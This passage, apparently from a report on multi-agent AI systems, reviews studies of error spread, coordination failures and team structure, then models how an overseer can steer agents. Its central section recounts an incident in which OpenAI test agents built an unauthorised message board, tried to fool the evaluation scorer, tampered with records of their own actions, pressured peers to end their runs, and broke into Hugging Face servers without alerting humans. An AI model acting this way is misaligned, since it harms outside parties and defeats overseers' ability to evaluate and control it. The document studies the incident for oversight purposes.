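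Performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchical systems, 10.5% in the flat ones and 23.7% in the linear ones. The ranking was the same for both models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and for both methods of introducing errors. The sizes of the drops are less certain, because the paper's conclusion reports larger drops for the hierarchical systems, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods.

The chain's poor result makes more sense when judged by the finished work instead of the number of agents affected. An error reaches the end of a chain if each agent passes it on once, and no agent along the way has a second version to compare. *AgentAsk* (2025), which audited 824 logs of multi-agent runs message by message, likewise traces many failures to a single error that cascades from one agent to the next. Most errors in its sample arose because an agent failed at work within its abilities or handed over unclear or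 incomplete information. According to Bisconti and colleagues, dense connections between agents speed up both coordination and the spread of errors, while sparse ones slow that spread but make it harder for the group to correct errors.

The experiment does not show that hierarchy alone protects a group. In the hierarchical systems, several agents worked on the same sub-task, so the higher agent could compare several versions of the answer. The main tests placed the fault in a debater or solver below the top. In a smaller test, Huang and colleagues compared faults in agents that give out work with faults in agents that do it. On the code task, a flat system called Camel scored 29.3 with a faulty worker and 25.3 with a faulty instructor. MetaGPT, a linear system, scored 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. The worker in Camel had difficulty recognising bad instructions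 because its role was to follow them.

The damage also depended on the task. Performance fell by 22.6% on code, 9.9% on arithmetic, 5.4% on judging texts and 4.7% on translation. Errors in meaning, such as a loop that starts at the wrong number, did more damage than errors in syntax, which models and compilers easily detect. The monitor described above failed because of the same difference between subtle and obvious errors. Some systems improved when the researchers inserted an obvious error, because the other agents asked for a revision that also fixed an older mistake.

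Huang and colleagues then added checks to the two weaker structures. In a linear system for writing code, a faulty agent cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3. Instructing every agent to challenge the work it received raised the score to 70.7. Adding an agent that inspected and corrected all messages instead raised it to 74.4, and combining the two measures raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. The agents still worked in a chain, so an overseer can sometimes substantially reduce the spread of errors without changing which agents talk to each other. The result comes from short programming exercises and models that are now old, and the inspecting agent could read every message, which an overseer with partial control often cannot do.

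### Five structures with equal budgets

A multi-agent system usually does more computing than a single agent, and it may perform better only for that reason. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this advantage by giving every system the same instructions, tools and total token budget (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 combinations.

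In the independent teams, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the decentralised teams, agents debated one another. The centralised teams had an orchestrator that handed out work and checked the results, and the hybrid teams added some direct messages between sub-agents. The relative failure rates in the table are derived from the average success rates.

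| Structure | Average success | Failures relative to one agent | "Error amplification" | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 44.3 |

Kim and colleagues estimated the figure of 17.2 from the logs of each run, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It does not mean seventeen times as many wrong answers, and their measure based on failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3. It is also not a value of R, because agents in the independent teams never exchanged messages and so could not copy from one another. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, error amplification by itself no longer predicted success (p = 0.658).

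Their count of error types shows more clearly what checking does. Single agents left out information they needed in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent teams, 11.2% for decentralised teams and 8.3% for centralised teams. Contradictions were also rarer with an orchestrator. But coordination introduced mistakes, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, in 1.8% of cases in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules.

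Whether an orchestrator improved the final result depended on the task. This table shows the change in success relative to a single agent.

| Task | Single agent's success | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
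| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis divides naturally into parts. One agent can read regulatory news while others study company filings or operations, and an orchestrator then combines their findings. Even here, the independent team achieved most of the centralised team's gain without an orchestrator, and the decentralised team's gain of 74.5% was close to the centralised team's.

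The opposite happens in the planning task. To make a diorite wall in the game Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the material and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting, although only the crafting was necessary. The agents used up tokens on messages to each other that they needed for reasoning.

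Kim and colleagues found that additional agents rarely helped once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), presents this threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. The rule correctly predicted whether coordination would help in 94% of the validation cases on software repair and command-line work. However, a team can still do worse when the single agent scores below the threshold, as the centralised team did on command-line work. The software repair and command-line benchmarks used only 20 tasks for each combination, so each result is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. Stronger models than those tested will pass 45% on more tasks, which would leave fewer tasks where a team improves accuracy.

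### What goes wrong inside teams

Averages reveal little about what the agents did. To find out, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read logs from seven popular multi-agent systems in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They developed a list of 14 kinds of failure from 150 logs, then used a language model to help classify failures in more than 1,600. The list, known as MAST, has three broad groups, and they report each group's share of the failures they recorded.

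| Group | Share | Most frequent failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Actions that contradict stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Verification | 23.5% | Approving wrong output (9.1%), too little checking (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

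A simple example of a design failure is an agent that keeps repeating a finished search because its set-up has no rule for when to move on. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes real cases of the other two groups, misalignment between agents and failures of verification, in teams that had to estimate probabilities. The misalignment occurred in a team whose agents criticised each other's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. The verification failure occurred in a team that worked in sequence, where the later agents produced a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

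The shares describe the failures that occurred, not how often the systems failed or how serious each failure was. A single agent can also repeat itself or stop too early, so much of the list does not concern errors that spread between agents.

MAST fits partial control less well than it fits a single company's system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST's logs came from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. When agents have separate principals and keep their own records, some MAST failures, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise in the same form. New failures also appear, such as an agent never discovering that another has an ability it needs. The shared workspace may also explain why withheld information made up only 0.8% of the failures in MAST, since agents that share a workspace have little to withhold. The groups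 in Anthropic's hiring decisions, by contrast, each held private facts and often failed to use them.

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared MAST with a longer list of 65 failure types and found that MAST had no counterpart for 63% of the failures developers had reported on GitHub. MAST did make finer distinctions about coordination. An overseer can use it as a checklist for coordination problems, but should not use its percentages to predict failures in another system.

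### When the group gets larger

More agents mean more messages, and agents can spend their effort coordinating instead of working. In 2026, researchers from the start-up investor Y Combinator and from Olam Labs asked 50 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to build a thriving civilisation in Minecraft within three hours. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'*, zombies killed many of the agents on the first night, and the group abandoned many of its ambitious plans, then became cautious and bureaucratic. For example, four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to apply one piece of bone meal to one block of wheat.

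This was an informal demonstration. Tom's Hardware reports no comparison with a smaller colony or one organised differently, so it is unclear whether the number of agents, the model or the instructions caused the trouble. Communication was useful in a later match between two teams of ten. When a software fault stopped the players from breaking blocks, the GPT agents diagnosed it and shared workarounds, while several Claude agents on the other team concluded that breaking blocks was impossible.

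Anthropic varied the size of the group more systematically. It asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to write a fantasy game together over 12 hours and measured the share of their proposed code changes that ended up in the shared program. That share fell as teams grew, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these models proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by having each agent keep largely to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 completed many changes while its agents also worked on shared files. All the games were poor, so these figures measure coordination, not the quality of the product.

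Groups cope better with work that needs little coordination. In a separate test, Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws, share what they learned on a forum and review one another's findings. The group, running on Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working alone found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's flaws were outside the parts of the code that the separate agents were told to search. Within those parts, both approaches used a similar number of tokens per flaw. An agent that missed a flaw did not spoil the others' work, so errors had little opportunity to spread.

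Some evidence suggests that fairly small teams use tokens most efficiently. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams developing web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight members, although total token use kept rising as teams grew. Kim and colleagues, who used fixed token budgets, argue that beyond three or four agents, each has too few tokens left to reason well.

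### Whether to put one agent in charge

An orchestrator can stop errors because everything passes through it. Suppose ten sub-agents believe whatever the orchestrator sends them. If the orchestrator checks nothing, an error by one sub-agent reaches the other nine. If it catches 80% of errors, each error reaches an average of 1.8 other sub-agents. But the orchestrator's own errors reach all ten, with no other agent in between to catch them.

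In experiments, centralised teams left out less information and contradicted themselves less, and hierarchical systems lost the least performance when a subordinate agent was faulty. But faults in the agents that assigned work did more damage than faults in the agents that carried it out. An overseer that relies on an orchestrator therefore has a strong reason to check the orchestrator's instructions and summaries separately, preferably with a method that does not depend on the same model.

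The orchestrator is also a bottleneck. Kim and colleagues' centralised teams needed almost four times as many turns as a single agent for nearly the same average success. A more capable orchestrator may not solve this, since on web research their centralised teams gained more from strong sub-agents than from a strong orchestrator. Anthropic's research system did beat a single agent by a wide margin, but it used 3.75 times as many tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, so its advantage reflects extra computing as well as how the agents were organised.

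Simply naming a leader seems to achieve little. In one version of the game experiment, Anthropic made one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it, but the results hardly differed from those of teams that organised themselves. A leader that cannot check or reject work may do nothing to stop errors from spreading.

This evidence supports checking more strongly than central command. Debate between equals matched an orchestrator on average success, and an inspecting agent rescued a chain of agents without taking charge of it. Under partial control, an overseer can rarely make another firm's agents obey its orchestrator, but it may still be able to check what those agents send to its own agents and stop unverified claims from spreading further.

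## Coordination the overseer did not arrange: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the experiments described so far, someone decided which agents could exchange messages. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing separately from one another found a way to communicate, formed teams and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had assigned them to do any of this. OpenAI had launched every agent and set every task, but the managers who handled its security incidents did not realise that the agents had become a group.

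The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and worked within limits that OpenAI set. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the logs, so many of their figures are estimates.

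The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a particular flaw in software. To pass, an agent has to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Each agent had instructions to use only the flaw named in its task. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

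### From a request for help to a shared search

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the first known message dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note asking for it on an internal service that many agents shared. The next day, other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. For each agent, leaving a note was just one more small thing to try after the obvious actions had failed, but the notes changed what later agents found when they searched. By 26 May, agents were using information from the notes to get internet access that OpenAI had not given them.

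In early July, the agents' activity caused the shared service to fail. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. The next evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a new request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

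At first, many agents asked about their own tasks. Within hours, the group worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the intended flaw, but the agents believed that the automated scorer would reject a flag obtained this way. They all shared this problem, so a general method of fooling the scorer would help every agent on the board. By 10 July, most of the messages were about finding one.

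Unlike the agents on the two routes, the ExploitGym agents had no conflict of interest with one another. Their local payoffs favored the same behavior, but that behavior worked against OpenAI's objective for the system, which was to measure how well each agent could do its assigned task alone.

### How the group organised itself

About ten hours after the request for help, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger compute budget. The first agent sent it a file of notes and left the research to it. The second agent became an orchestrator, although nobody had appointed it. It noticed that agents were duplicating one another's work and sent out hundreds of assignments.

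While it was active, this agent issued roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. Agents that accepted its assignments often delegated parts of them, so its influence extended beyond its own messages. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work traceable to this agent. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

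In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this agent had real authority without formal authority. It held the founder's notes and had the budget to keep working, and other agents did what it asked. An overseer who looked for an orchestrator in OpenAI's design would not have found one.

The agents also developed rules for sharing work. An agent could claim ownership of a job, ask others to hold off, veto a proposal or tell the group to stop. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to replace the file because only the owner was supposed to do so. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

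Such rules spread unevenly. One agent introduced a scheme for sorting replies, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent introduced much the same scheme to deal with clutter, apparently without knowing of the first. Other agents gradually copied the second scheme, though no designer had chosen it.

### Working to satisfy a check that did not exist

The agents' belief about the scorer came from the published ExploitGym paper and code, which some of them had read. These set two conditions for success. The agent must submit the right flag, and it must have used the intended flaw to get it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's own version of the scorer did not check the second condition. Wijk and colleagues reached the same understanding. An agent could therefore have passed by submitting the flag that the group already knew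 how to produce, but some agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had it.

Normal use of the test gave the agents no feedback that could correct this mistake. The scorer ran only after an agent submitted its answer, and OpenAI's system then shut the agent down, so it could not report back to the others. The agents also passed the mistake on along with useful knowledge. When the founder handed over its work, it told its successor both that the group could produce the flags and that the scorer was strict. This was reinforcing feedback of the kind described in the previous section, because the more agents worked on the problem of the strict scorer, the more messages a newcomer found that were based on that assumption.

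The belief also changed what agents were willing to risk. Agents that had seen a flag obtained by the forbidden route called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to disqualify them whatever they did later. An agent that thinks it has no chance of passing also thinks it has nothing to lose by volunteering for a dangerous experiment. Such an agent probably did have a passing answer available, so it was giving up much more than it thought.

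The orchestrator made use of this by assigning some agents to recruit others that had little budget left. The recruiters asked them to run experiments that might end their runs but could reveal something about the scorer. Several volunteers crashed or ended their runs, and some of them gave the group useful information. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that the agent was already poisoned and that its sacrifice would save hundreds of others. Another agent, which still had a very large budget, agreed to end its run early after reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

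Other agents considered the same choice and declined. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment prepared to try it, then estimated that it had more than a 10% chance of spoiling the agent's own submission and would help only in an unlikely case. The agent cancelled the experiment minutes before submitting. Agents also interfered with some records of their own actions, mostly hoping to satisfy the check they imagined.

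### Why hundreds of agents joined the attack

The group became interested in Hugging Face because agents thought it might hold information about the scorer or records of earlier attempts at the test. Early on 11 July, one agent made the first breach and another confirmed it on the board. Participation among the agents on the board then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Wijk and colleagues calculated the second figure from 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, some of which may have taken part only briefly.

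So at least 480 of the roughly 700 attackers came from this established group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and these 533 had already found the board and stayed on it while others discussed cheating. Their behavior therefore does not mean that 90% of OpenAI's agents would attack another company given the chance.

To find out why agents joined, the investigators had an AI system classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that started during the busiest hour. One agent could have several reasons. The investigators did not have time to check the results carefully.

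| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

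Only a quarter of these agents cited an assignment or the division of labour, so the orchestrators cannot account for most of the sudden growth. The news that a breach had worked seems to have mattered more, because it changed what looked promising to hundreds of agents at once. Many had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help them. The agent that later coordinated much of the attack reasoned that even a failed search might turn up something new for the others.

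Agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, so ignorance of the rules was not the main problem either. One agent concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious, and another that continued the attack but avoided the most damaging actions. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

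Some agents treated the board as the authority to consult, which occasionally held them back. One agent wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, but thought this might be manipulative and asked the group to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first obeyed. In a case that OpenAI describes, the group instead pressed an agent to proceed. The agent had paused because it doubted that it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

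The attack began to fade early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. The investigators suspect an external cause but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public, OpenAI linked it to its own tests.

### Where coordination failed

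Despite their rules, the agents often interfered with one another. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, received no reply and went ahead. Another asked the group to leave its files alone, then found them overwritten. During the attack, one agent's programs kept blocking a queue that others needed, and the agent ignored their requests to pause. After an agent posted under another's name by mistake, some agents adopted a way of proving who had written a message, but at least one acted on a message without checking its proof.

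The group was also prone to seeing patterns in noise. The agents' working environments sometimes restarted without warning, and the agents wanted to know why. After a few restarts, one agent announced when the next wave would come and told others to get ready. It was wrong, and others quickly said so. Later, another agent inferred an interval from two waves of restarts and persuaded others to bring their plans forward, but its prediction was also wrong. The agents did better when one of them set up automatic logging, which gave the group more reliable evidence than anecdotes.

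By 13 July, the group had not found a general way to deceive the scorer, and OpenAI concludes that the whole effort did not improve the agents' scores. Wijk and colleagues still believe that the group reached several intermediate goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably have missed. They could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

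Poor coordination limited the harm that colluding agents did in *Colosseum*, but it protected Hugging Face much less. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, none of which helped them pass the test. An overseer that judges a poorly coordinated group by how well the group achieves its own aim will therefore underestimate the harm the group can do to others while pursuing that aim.

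### Testing the explanations

Commentators and OpenAI have pointed to several causes, most often the impossible tasks. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress, quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, said that roughly 200 impossible tasks essentially triggered the incident. His figure corresponds to OpenAI's finding that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If the 93% counts each task once, the agents discussed at most 15 of the 700 tasks that some model had solved before.

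That is strong evidence about which agents sought help, but weaker evidence that impossible tasks were enough to cause the attack. If OpenAI had launched only 10,000 agents and spread the tasks evenly among them, about 2,200 would have received a task that no model had solved, yet only about 1,200 agents used the board. The real number of launches was higher, so many agents with such tasks probably never joined. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to agents that spent an exceptionally large amount of reasoning on their tasks and rarely gave up. An unsolvable task does little harm if the agent stops and reports that it is stuck, but an agent with a large budget and no good reason to stop continues its local search and tries stranger and stranger actions.

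Tasks may also be called "impossible" for different reasons. A task that no model has solved may just be very hard. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw, which is well above 22%. One possible reason for the gap is that OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent got it, so models may have "solved" some impossible tasks by other means. The tasks that led to the first notes in May were a different case. An OpenAI researcher said at the Black Hat security conference that staff had forgotten to upload a file one task required, according to SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026).

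The agents could not have met without some shared infrastructure. They all used an internal service that did not keep its users' activity separate, and they noticed traces of one another there before they began to communicate on purpose. In early July, OpenAI erased the old board and closed several of the paths that agents had used. Agents that were looking for a new channel found one quickly. They were exchanging messages by a new route within about a day of the restart, and Wijk and colleagues found that they used several other places as well. This is only a rough test of how much the agents depended on the original channel, because OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier board existed, so its agents may have learned to look for such a channel.

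Most of the agents were copies of one model, which probably made cooperation easier. The first request for help was so terse that an outsider would struggle to understand it, but other agents understood such messages at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. That similarity may also explain why the same sorting scheme was invented twice, separately. Unlike the deadlocked agents in *DPBench*, these agents could divide up the work, because each found different messages on the board and had a different budget left.

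Still, the agents did not have to run the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined the same board, which SC Media reports was open to agents running different models on different tests. A shared model also does not explain why so many agents made the same mistake about the scorer. They could have made it independently after reading the same paper, or picked it up from one another's messages. The founder's handover shows that at least some copying took place. As with the matching reports in the previous section, agreement among a thousand agents was weak evidence that they were right.

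None of these three explanations accounts for the agents' willingness to help strangers. An agent that wanted only to pass its own test could have read the board, taken what it needed and let others run the risks. Wijk and colleagues looked at many transcripts and did not notice this kind of free-riding. OpenAI believes this willingness came from training. In some of its training tasks, agents can delegate work to other agents and exchange messages with them. OpenAI thinks agents generalised from these tasks to situations where it had given them no such tools. It found that unauthorised communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model.

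That trend fits OpenAI's explanation, but it also fits others. An improvised board was available during the model's training, so agents may have learned to use such boards because the boards sometimes helped them complete tasks. In that case, the cause was the earlier failure to keep agents apart, and approved multi-agent training may have contributed little. The agents may also have become better at finding channels as they became more capable. Wijk and colleagues mention that improvised boards have also appeared in incidents with other companies' agents, which makes a peculiarity of one OpenAI training run less likely to be the whole cause. Multi-agent training in general could still be a cause, since other companies also build systems of cooperating agents.

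One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training to collaborate might also explain why agents treated requests on the board as instructions. *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since announced training that will teach models to distrust instructions from other agents outside approved channels. If that makes agents less likely to follow such instructions, it will show that training can reduce the problem, but not that training caused it. A better test of the cause would give the same unsolvable tasks and the same shared service to two versions of a model, only one of which had trained alongside other agents. Wijk and colleagues could not make this comparison because their investigation did not cover the behaviour's origin in training and OpenAI had withdrawn the research model from use.

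## How far control of a few agents reaches

In the Hugging Face incident, one agent got many others to work on its assignments despite having no authority over them. An overseer that directs only a few agents would want to exert that much influence deliberately. The number of agents it needs to control depends mostly on how the others respond to what they see.

### Pulling on an average

Many agents adjust towards their neighbours, as drivers do when they match the speed of the traffic around them. A small model shows how far an overseer can exploit this. Describe each agent's behaviour by a number. The overseer wants everyone at 0, but each uncontrolled agent has a private goal of 1. The overseer holds a share q of the group at 0. An uncontrolled agent at x keeps moving at a speed proportional to

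(group average − x) + k(1 − x),

where k is the strength of the private goal compared with the pull of the group. In a large group where everyone sees everyone, all the uncontrolled agents approach the same x. The group average is then (1 − q)x, because the controlled agents contribute 0. Movement stops when

(1 − q)x − x + k(1 − x) = 0, which gives x = k/(k + q).

With q = 0.2 and k = 0.1, the uncontrolled agents settle at one third. The table gives x for other values.

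| Share controlled | k = 0.01 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

If the agents have no private goal, k is 0 and even one controlled agent eventually brings everyone to 0, although controlling 1% of the group takes twenty times as long as controlling 20%. If the agents have a private goal, the controlled agents weaken its effect but never remove it. Bringing the others halfway to 0 requires controlling a share of the group equal to k, and bringing them to 0.1 requires nine times k, which is 90% of the group when k = 0.1.

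The overseer can sometimes compensate by exaggerating. If it holds its 20% at −0.5 instead of 0, the uncontrolled agents in the example settle at 0. This works only if the controlled agents can go past the target without doing harm. A car can drive more slowly than the overseer wants traffic to go, but a robot cannot return a tool more than once. The overseer also needs to know k, which it can estimate from how the uncontrolled agents respond. If it controls 10% of the group and the rest settle at 0.6, then k = qx/(1 − x) = 0.15, and the model predicts that doubling its share to 20% would bring them to 0.43.

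Influence also fades with distance. Suppose the agents stand in a long line, each sees only the agents next to it, and the overseer holds the agent at one end at 0. With k = 0.1, the effect shrinks by about 36% with each step along the line. The first uncontrolled agent settles at 0.36, the third at 0.74, and the tenth at 0.99, which is almost where it would settle without the overseer.

### Driver nodes

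So far, the controlled agents have held one position, but an overseer could also vary their behaviour over time and try to steer every other agent separately. Engineers call a system controllable if suitable signals can take it from any starting state to any desired state in finite time.

Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, worked out how many agents need their own signal for an overseer to control a whole network. In their model, a link means that one agent affects another. Each agent's state changes at a rate equal to the sum of the states of the agents that link to it, weighted by the strength of each link, plus any outside signal. The driver nodes are the agents that give the overseer control of the whole network when each receives a different signal. Testing for controllability directly requires the strength of every link, and *Control Principles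 of Complex Networks* (2015) notes that these strengths are often unknown. Liu and colleagues proved that for almost all strengths, the pattern of links alone determines the smallest number of driver nodes.

The rule uses a maximum matching, which is a largest possible set of links in which no two start at the same agent and no two end at the same agent. Every agent that no link in this set points to is a driver node. If the links in the set point to every agent, one driver node is enough.

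In a chain where each agent affects only the next, all the links can be in the matching, so the overseer needs to drive only the agent at the head. A star needs many more driver nodes. If a hub affects three other agents that do not affect one another, only one of the three links can be in the matching, because all three start at the hub. The driver nodes are then the hub and two of the outer agents, three out of four. Driving the hub alone is not enough because the outer agents all receive its state in fixed proportions, so it cannot move one of them without moving the others.

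An orchestrator that broadcasts one instruction to ten sub-agents would be a star of this kind, and the rule would give ten driver nodes among the eleven agents. But an orchestrator can usually send each sub-agent a different message. The model cannot represent this because each agent has a single state that it passes along all its links.

Liu and colleagues applied the rule to 37 real networks. These are some of their results.

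| Network | Nodes | Share that are driver nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of a manufacturing company | 77 | 1.3% |
| Users of the website Slashdot | 82,168 | 4.5% |
| Mobile phone users | 36,595 | 20.4% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 32.5% |
| Email users | 3,188 | 42.6% |
| A peer-to-peer file network | 10,876 | 55.2% |
| Gene regulation in yeast | 4,441 | 96.5% |

The company needs only one driver node because its 77 members have 2,228 links among them. Networks need fewer driver nodes when they are dense and their links are evenly spread than when they are sparse and a few nodes are heavily connected. In a large random network, the share of nodes that must be driver nodes falls roughly as e^(−c/2), where c is the average number of links per node, counting both incoming and outgoing links. That share is about 5% with an average of six links and 0.7% with ten.

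Driver nodes also tend not to be the best-connected nodes. An agent that everyone listens to pushes all its listeners the same way. Controlling it may well be the best way to move the whole group in one direction, but it is a poor way to steer agents separately.

### What the count leaves out

In *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* (2011), Cowan, Chastain and colleagues accepted the mathematics but objected to the model's assumption that an agent stays in its current state forever if nothing influences it. Most real systems drift back towards some state of their own, like a driver who slows down for an obstacle and then speeds up again.

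This tendency amounts to a link from each agent to itself. These self-links can all belong to one matching, because no two of them share a start or an end. Every agent then has a chosen link pointing to it, so a single signal is enough to control any network, including the yeast gene network in which Liu and colleagues had counted over 96% of genes as needing their own signal. Cowan and colleagues called this conclusion neither reasonable nor practical for real systems, and took it as a reason to doubt this use of the theory.

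One signal may also have to enter the network at many places. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) distinguishes driver nodes from driven nodes, which are the nodes a signal enters directly. When every node has a self-link, the matching rule produces one driver node connected to every node in the network. An overseer connected this way would be acting directly on every agent. Cowan and colleagues showed that a smaller set of entry points is enough, provided every other agent is downstream of at least one of them.

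They also object that control that is possible in principle may still take an impractical amount of effort. Suppose the overseer can reach two agents only through one shared signal. In each round, the first agent keeps 90% of its previous state, the second keeps 40%, and both add the signal. They start at 0, and the overseer wants the first at 1 and the second at −1 after two rounds. A signal of 4 followed by −2.6 does this. The required signals grow quickly as the two percentages get closer.

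| Share the second agent keeps | First signal | Second signal |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 | −2.6 |
| 80% | 20 | −17 |
| 89% | 200 | −179 |
| 90% | impossible | impossible |

In the last row, the two agents are identical and always do the same thing, so no signal can separate them. The theory excludes such cases as coincidences that almost never occur. But copies of one language model with the same instructions may often respond almost identically. A shared signal would then work well for moving all the copies together but very poorly for getting them to divide up work.

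Reaching a state is also easier than staying in it. The overseer must send a signal of 0.1 every round to keep the first agent at 1, but keeping the 40% agent at −1 requires a signal of −0.6, and one signal cannot have both values. Cowan and colleagues note that the number of independent signals limits how many quantities an overseer can hold at chosen values. Most overseers want to hold something steady, such as a safe distance between robots, so this limit matters more to them than the number of driver nodes.

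### Steering only some of the agents

An overseer rarely needs every agent in an exact state. In *Non-Fragility and Partial Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhao, Guan and Wang (2016) study groups in which each agent moves towards its neighbours and only one, the leader, receives an outside signal. They call a subset of the agents partially controllable if the signal can bring each agent in it to any chosen state in a finite time, wherever the other agents end up.

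If two identical followers see only their leader, the overseer can bring the leader and either follower to any two states, but it cannot steer both followers separately. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, the leader and one follower form a maximal controllable group, because adding the other follower would make the group uncontrollable. If only one follower matters, perhaps because it carries medicine while the other carries laundry, the overseer has all the control it needs.

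Other firms can withdraw their agents without asking, so the overseer also needs to know whether it would keep control if some of them left. In a chain with the leader at one end, losing any agent in the middle cuts the leader off from every agent beyond it. In better-connected groups, Zhao and colleagues found that for almost all link strengths the leader can still steer all the remaining agents unless the lost ones include a cutset, a set whose removal splits the network. If the smallest cutset has three members, the overseer can lose any two followers and keep control of the rest. To protect its influence over one important agent, the overseer only needs to know how many agents would have to leave to cut every path from the leader to that agent.

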